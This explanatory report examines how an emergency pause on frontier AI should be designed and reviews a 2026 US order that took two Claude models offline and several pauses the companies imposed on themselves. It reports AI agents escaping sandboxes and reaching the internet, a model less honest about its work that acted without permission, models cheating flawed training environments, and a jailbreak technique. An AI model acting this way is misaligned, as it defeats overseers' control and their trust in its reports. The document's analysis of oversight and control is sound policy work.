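# Design requirements for an emergency pause on advanced AI: triggers, evidence, time limits and restart rules

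## What an emergency pause on AI is and the five things it must settle

An emergency pause on AI is a temporary stop to some of the work on advanced AI, such as training new models, using them inside the company that built them, or releasing them to customers. A company can impose a pause on itself, several companies can agree to one, or governments can compel one. Whoever imposes it is responding to an acute danger and intends the work to resume. A pause mainly binds *frontier developers*, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

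A developer that pauses loses revenue and possibly its lead, so it will not stop for long just because someone says it should. It will want to know what triggered the pause, whether its rivals have also stopped, and what it must do to restart. The public worries that developers will announce a pause and secretly keep working. A credible pause has to address both concerns with rules written in advance, because they are hard to negotiate during an emergency.

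### What there is to pause

A *training run* is the computation that sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It often takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which the model receives a score for each attempt at a task, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a payment system, that let it carry out a task over many steps.

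How much a pause can restrict a released model depends on how the company distributed it. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can withdraw it by cutting off access. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. No one can recall those copies, so a pause can prevent new open-weight releases but can do very little about earlier ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, found a four-step procedure for pausing development in Meta's policy but nothing on withdrawing a released model, probably because Meta released its models openly.

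| What stops | What that means in practice | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The developer halts a run, or does not start the next one | A company for its own runs; a group of companies by agreement; a state by law; a group of states by treaty |
| Internal use | Staff and agents stop working with an unreleased model | Usually the company, since outsiders seldom know what it is running; a group of companies, a state or a group of states would need inspectors or reporting duties |
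| Release | The developer delays a model or withdraws a hosted one | Any of the four, each within its own reach |
| Access to tools | Agents lose the internet, code execution or payments | A company for its own agents; a group of companies by a common standard; a state or group of states, which could also direct cloud and network operators |
| AI used for AI research | Agents stop writing code and running experiments for the next model | The company; any wider order depends on access to the company's records |

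The rows differ most in how easily an outsider can check them. Releases are easy to check because customers notice when a model doesn't come out. Training is harder to check. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, arguing in June 2026 for an option to pause, conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. AI research by AI agents is probably even harder to detect, because from outside it looks like a data centre doing ordinary work.

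### Off switches, shutdown orders and moratoriums

A kill switch is a piece of engineering, though people often call for one together with a pause. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines it as a way to quickly shut down whatever processes seem to be contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The explainer compares it to the safety systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous.

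Such a switch could be placed at several levels. In hardware, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests building the control into the chips themselves, so that they run only while an authority sends them a signal every minute (reported in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). Network controls range from blocking one internet address to severing the connections among many. A provider can also restrict its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a hosted model. Closer to the application, it can block a *harness*, the code around a model that gives it memory and tools and so makes it an agent. At any of these levels, someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company, may control the switch.

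The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues think that address filtering, API restrictions, a blocked harness or disconnected chips could be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once, with more disruption to bystanders. Before ordering anything, an official would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

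Shutting off one model may not stop the harmful activity. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness can be as small as 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when the first is shut off. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be sure to work. That seems too strong for hosted models, because their providers could all refuse the same harness, but it is hard to dispute for an open-weight copy on somebody's own machines. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build and a global one almost impossible.

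An emergency pause may well use such switches, but it stops people from doing a kind of work, which requires authority as well as technical means. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 paper in which Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, the gap was legal rather than technical. The figures depend on Perez's own classification of the incidents, so the exact proportions deserve some caution. Still, they suggest that engineers could often have shut the system down if anyone had had the clear right to tell them to.

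A *shutdown order* supplies that right for a single case. It is a government's legal command to one company to restrict or switch off a particular system. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force two Anthropic models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the department had no coherent standard for when to do so. Such an order leaves every competitor free to carry on, and it need not have an end date.

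A *long-term moratorium* would last longer than a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI. It divides that halt into three stages: dealing with the immediate danger, then a short-term pause of months to years, then a moratorium that could last decades. In this plan, the pause gives time to build what a moratorium needs. Someone who opposes a moratorium can still want a pause, but will want firm assurance that the pause will not become a moratorium.

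### The five requirements

That assurance is one of five things a pause must settle in advance. The five are a public trigger, evidence that no single party controls, restrictions that bind rivals alike, a time limit, and rules for restarting.

The *trigger* is the event, measurement or finding that starts the pause. Unless it is published in advance, whoever holds the power to pause can act arbitrarily or keep waiting for a clearer sign until it is too late. A *harm trigger* fires only after damage has occurred. It is easy to agree on but useless if the first serious accident is irreversible. A *warning trigger* fires on signs of danger, and will sometimes fire when there is no real danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the example of a model reaching a measurable capability such as autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself onto new computers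 and keep running without help. Barnett and Scher leave the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers as an open research question. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single AI project, offers a partial answer. Any worried member of staff can start a first halt, but longer pauses need increasingly senior approval, so a false alarm causes little disruption.

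Somebody must then establish that the trigger condition has been met, and everyone with the relevant information has a stake in the answer. A developer can run weak tests and report that its model is safe. A government can exaggerate a finding against a company it dislikes, and the company's rivals have a reason to help. *Shared evidence*, which the parties and an independent body can all examine, guards against this manipulation. It matters equally when starting and ending a pause, and during the pause each party needs it to know that the others have stopped. In practice, it requires an *independent verifier*, an outside body with enough access to a developer's models and records to check its claims. Financial Express reports that Jason Goldman, one of four experts advising California on an emergency shutdown mechanism, has also asked who verifies what an AI company says about its own safety.

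If one company stops, even on sound evidence, its competitors have a strong reason to continue, and a company that expects this has a reason not to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better if all held back. Clark and Favaro warn that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic had already acted on that logic earlier in 2026, when it loosened its 2023 pledge to halt dangerous work and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A *symmetric restriction* applies the same rule to every developer or state able to do the dangerous thing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's own conditions for a meaningful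 pause, which are that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and that each can verify the others have stopped. Barnett and Scher allow a short-term exception. If American companies are far enough ahead, the United States could pause alone and use the lead to negotiate, but with a small lead or none, China would have to stop at the same time.

An authority that can stop an industry may be tempted to abuse that power, and may keep it after the emergency has passed. A *time limit* is a date on which the pause lapses unless someone renews it by a stated procedure. Those who want to continue the pause must then make their case again in public. The drawback is that a reluctant developer can wait, keeping its staff and chips ready for the day the pause ends. A very short limit encourages this, while a very long one starts to look like a moratorium. *International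 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

As the end date of a pause approaches, investors and customers will want the work to resume, and in a contest between states the armed forces may too. Vermeer doubts that the incentives favour using a kill switch even where building one is easy, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts its owner at a competitive disadvantage. Both problems grow with each week of a pause. A *restart rule* sets in advance the conditions for resuming, the procedure and who judges whether the conditions are met, so that the decision does not go to whoever presses hardest. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for developers, lets them resume only after certain safety thresholds are reached. The restart rule can conflict with the time limit if the date arrives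 before the conditions are met. Resuming by default would then make the conditions merely advisory, while staying stopped by default would make the pause open-ended. A renewal procedure can resolve this if it names who decides and on what evidence.

### The open letter of 2023

The best-known request for a pause left most of this open. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

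The letter did address symmetry in principle, by asking that the pause include "all key actors". It named no trigger beyond the judgement that the moment had come, and it did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested the amount of computation in a training run as one possible threshold. The pause was to be "verifiable", but the letter did not say how it would be verified or by whom. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay on what such proposals leave out, objects that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. The pause was to last "at least" six months, with no maximum. Protocols audited by outside experts were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" before work restarted, but the letter did not say who would decide whether that standard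 had been met or what would happen if six months passed without any protocols.

Critics said that a pause would hand an advantage to those who ignored it. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also conceded that the work it wanted done during the pause would take longer than six months. Its reply is weaker for a longer pause, which would give others more time to catch up. No joint pause followed. By 2025 the institute was asking for something closer to a moratorium, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

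### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from petitions to government orders, draft laws and stops that companies imposed on themselves. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies warned in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The same month, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* treats this as a real failure of control but notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In September researchers who had left OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI could soon be able to destroy humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide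 slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI division and SpaceXAI agreed with him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed collective action, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches about two years earlier, ordered a panel of experts to study them, and a federal AI Kill Switch Act was waiting in committee. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. They also find that lawmakers' kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

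## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

Late in the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. By about ten that night, nobody anywhere could use either model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people on the various sides, reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order was a narrow kind of pause because it restricted access but not training. It is still a useful test case because Anthropic opposed it and nobody had written rules for it beforehand.

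The closest thing to a rule was an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump added that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing,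 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Commerce still imposed a licence, using older export-control law that the executive order had not changed.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that resemble hacking attempts.

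Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

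Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a call about something else, but Politico's source, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

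Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. At 1 p.m., according to the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over three calls that officials had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" wherever located, as Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes him, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not formally order Anthropic to switch the models off. US export rules treat giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the country as a *deemed export*, equivalent to sending it abroad. The restriction therefore covered foreign residents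 of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the only sure way to comply was to cut everyone off.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico was reporting a possible deal. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempting Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

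Sources disagree about how long the outage lasted because they use different end dates. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) gives 18 days, counting from 12 June to the lifting of the controls on 30 June. Fable 5's users had to wait one more day, for a total of 19. Some headlines round loosely to "two weeks" or "three weeks". Neither 18 nor 19 days is quite right for Mythos 5. Approved US organisations could use it again after 14 days, but other partners, including foreign ones, were still restricted in practice after the legal controls ended, as Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access on 30 June.

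### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration made its case mostly through unnamed officials and David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who posted on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware reports his claim that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". Anthropic gave its version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night the models went down, and in a longer post on 30 June. Albergotti (2026) reported a further explanation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person.

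| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak open up? | Parts of Mythos's hacking ability that threaten national security (Axios) | A few software flaws and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, all routine defensive work (Anthropic) | Disputed |
| Could other models do the same? | Other models fall below the bar Mythos set (Axios) | All eight other models it tested reproduced the demonstration (Anthropic) | Both may be true, since officials meant general ability and Anthropic meant this technique |
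| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused a fix (Tom's Hardware) | It never refused a fix, and the first call contained no details, according to a source close to the company | Disputed, though Anthropic clearly did not withdraw Fable 5 when asked |
| Had a China-linked group reached Mythos? | One unnamed source says officials suspected so (Albergotti) | Officials did not raise it in the talks on the jailbreak | Unconfirmed |

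On the first question, the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report is Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. According to her account in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they asked for ordinary repairs, and they needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. She thinks this should never have led to an export control. Anthropic gave her the report, so she isn't a neutral appointee, but her description is specific and fits Anthropic's test results for GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

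The government has published nothing comparable. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, Commerce's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as a national-security failure. Anthropic has the stronger technical argument on the public evidence, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a government with good secret evidence would also have published nothing.

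It is harder to say who behaved badly on 12 June. A senior White House official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials also said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, which Anthropic flatly denied. No record of the calls is public, and most of the people describing them are unnamed and belong to one side of the dispute.

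### The order against the five requirements

Anthropic had no way to look up which findings would take a model offline. The threshold in the executive order was not due until August and would come from a classified process. After the shutdown, an official told Axios that anything at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. That is a rough trigger based on a model's capability, whereas the shutdown order followed a finding of one way around one model's safeguards. According to press accounts, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If any bypass is enough to justify a shutdown, no model as capable as Mythos can go on general release.

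Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four measures: how much more the technique lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A jailbreak would score low on the first measure if weaker models already offered the same help without one. The scale would be a decent basis for a warning trigger, but the companies it would bind are writing it, and Anthropic's June proposal doesn't set a score at which a model must be taken offline.

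Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it had no confirmation of this when it withdrew the models from, by its own description, hundreds of millions of people. The government, Anthropic and Amazon reviewed the report together over the next two weeks, while the models were already offline. A body like CAISI could have examined the report before the order was issued. CAISI would have been less independent because it is part of the department that issued the order, but its review would still have been better than relying on verbal evidence.

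The order bound only Anthropic. Officials said the reason was that no other model reached Mythos's level. That reason holds up if the danger was the underlying model and the jailbreak merely showed that its safeguards could fail, but not if the danger was what the jailbreak produced. Rivals' models could produce the same thing, and they stayed on sale. The government never said publicly which danger it meant. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without any order, so the two leading developers ended the month under similar limits but no common rule.

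Lutnick's restriction ran "until further notice", so it needed no renewal, and the administration never had to publicly justify keeping it in place. In the days after the first talks, prediction market traders put the chance of restoration by 1 July at about 55%, which suggests customers had little to plan around.

The letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no conditions that would end the restriction once Anthropic met them. Sacks said the restriction should end once Anthropic had patched the flaw. By 30 June the company had trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the terms for restarting went beyond that one jailbreak. In a private letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and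 report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Some of these commitments may well be good policy, but Anthropic made them while its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Other developers also cannot read them to learn what a restart requires.

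### Who bore the costs

Much of the disruption fell on customers. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption for customers who could switch. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software also faced a legal problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool that might pass requests to a controlled model, because a foreign employee's use of such a tool could count as an export.

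Security teams lost access to Mythos 5, which some had been using to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the order was hampering defensive work. Allied countries lost the same capability, although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. Anthropic lost sales and time against its competitors. After Fable 5 returned, its users had a slightly worse product because the new classifier wrongly blocks more ordinary coding and debugging requests.

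Some of the damage may last longer. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before relying on the most capable American models. She thinks this will benefit Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. She offers no figures for this forecast, but the incentive she describes is real.

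### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's conduct looks more reasonable if we assume it was right about the jailbreak. Anyone who reads a full description of a jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Publishing the reasons for the order would have shown attackers how to use it, and a week's notice would have given them time to do so. A provider can restore a hosted model within a day, but nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records. An official deciding on a Friday afternoon, with several companies calling to warn of a danger, has some excuse for acting immediately.

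thezvi, a critic of the order who calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been", still argues that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a voluntary pause would have prevented the affair.

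But the argument only justifies keeping the method from the public. Anthropic needed more detail than anyone because it had to write the patch, and Amazon had already told it about the flaw. A government can keep the method secret and still publish the level of danger at which it will act, show the evidence for a given case to the company and a cleared outside reviewer, and release a general description once the flaw is closed. Anthropic's account of 30 June shows that such a description need not help attackers much. The strongest reason for speed might excuse an unexplained order on 12 June, but hardly one that was still unexplained on 26 June.

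### The Center for Data Innovation's alternative

Maldonado's remedy borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a software flaw tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. The government would notify the developer of a jailbreak confidentially and in writing. The developer could respond, and would have a fixed period to patch its safeguards and show that the patch works. Regulators would escalate only if that failed, starting with measures short of a shutdown, such as extra safeguards on the one dangerous behaviour or access for vetted users only. The developer could appeal. Only a credible risk of catastrophic harm would justify going straight to a global shutdown.

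Her best evidence that a milder measure was available is that the settlement restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted institutions. She also wants a standard severity rating for jailbreaks, and would require the government to show, before restricting an American hosted model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. Going by Anthropic's test results, the June order would have failed that requirement.

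Maldonado's scheme works well when both sides agree that something is broken, but in June they disagreed about that. A repair period achieves little if the developer says there is nothing to repair. Someone would have to rule on the disagreement within days, and she doesn't say who would rule or who would hear the appeal. The exception for catastrophic harm has a similar weakness, because an administration in a hurry will usually believe that it faces such harm. She also asks Congress to write the executive order of 2 June into law. That alone would not create the shutdown power or the limits on it, because the order sets up a voluntary scheme and expressly does not create a licence. Congress would have to add her procedural protections separately.

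### What has changed since

Practice has changed more than law. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. OpenAI has phased a release at the government's request. On 13 June, before either step, a person familiar with the order told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime". The order's legal basis remains doubtful. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, note that Commerce had for years advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked it. The lawyers accept that foreign military intelligence services might want such a model, but they find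 no precedent for turning that risk into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. A customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that he appeared to have made a significant new use of his powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the June controls but did not give up its claim to the power it used to impose them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would put shutdown triggers into statute, is still a proposal, as is California's plan for its own emergency power.

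## Pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work without a government order. Both restarted after repairing what they thought was wrong. A voluntary pause avoids some of the problems of the June shutdown, because a developer knows its own models better than the Commerce Department does and can halt a training run without cutting off customers. But it also lets the developer decide when the danger has passed, even though it loses money each week it waits.

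### What set the pauses off

The earliest pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their *sandbox*, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's incident report, one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the company had not understood what they implied. After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

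OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be much better at hacking than its predecessors. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

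On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission during tests, because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post published on 31 August, describes the pauses that followed.

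On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with its broadest pause, described in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. About a week later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. In internal tests, the new model was less honest than Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI told the Journal that this case was separate from the pause.

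In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. No incident prompted this latest delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | How long | Terms for restarting |
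|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research systems, July | Hugging Face incident | Frontier models running with code execution or internet tools | A more limited form of code execution, restored fairly quickly | Varied; many Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August | Each job had to meet new security controls |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer | Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks, exact dates unpublished | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
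| OpenAI, largest training run, summer | As above | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Parts of development, and release | Astra work that met the strictest security rules | 25 days, until OpenAI judged it ready for release | Safeguards that satisfied OpenAI's own framework |
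| OpenAI, most capable models, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Customer products, apparently | 11 days, to 1 October | Gap confirmed closed and further security tests done |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Poor results in alignment tests | The planned release | Work on the same base model | No return planned | None; OpenAI hopes to build later models from the same base |
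| Anthropic, cyber evaluations, August | Incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Other work | Resumed by 31 August | Testers had to adopt containment and monitoring practices |
| Anthropic, training environments, August | As above | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A new monitoring classifier, and manual review for some |
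| Anthropic, next model, November | A higher standard set by the company | Pretraining | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic's own satisfaction with security and alignment |

In every row, the company itself made the decision. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September and Anthropic's post of 31 August do not name the person or committee responsible.

### How much stopped

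Most of these pauses restricted only a small part of each company's work. When OpenAI announced its two-week halt, smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products were under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Such a narrow pause may be reasonable, because the danger came from capable models with tools in badly sealed environments, and OpenAI needed smaller runs to test its new safeguards. But a narrow pause is very hard to detect from outside. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two weeks, so an outsider could not have verified the pause even with a list of its training runs.

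OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the work, and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation into the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The delays probably hurt the company more than the expense did.

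In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about whether pausing was needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety work. Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a public split. But two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies' actions that month were probably fairly similar, although they described them very differently.

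Anthropic had already tried a more methodical pause in the spring. It trains models on practice tasks, called environments, and some of these had flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. By April, staff were producing environments faster than they could vet them. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems. It also set a proper restart rule, which required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

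### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, counted from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

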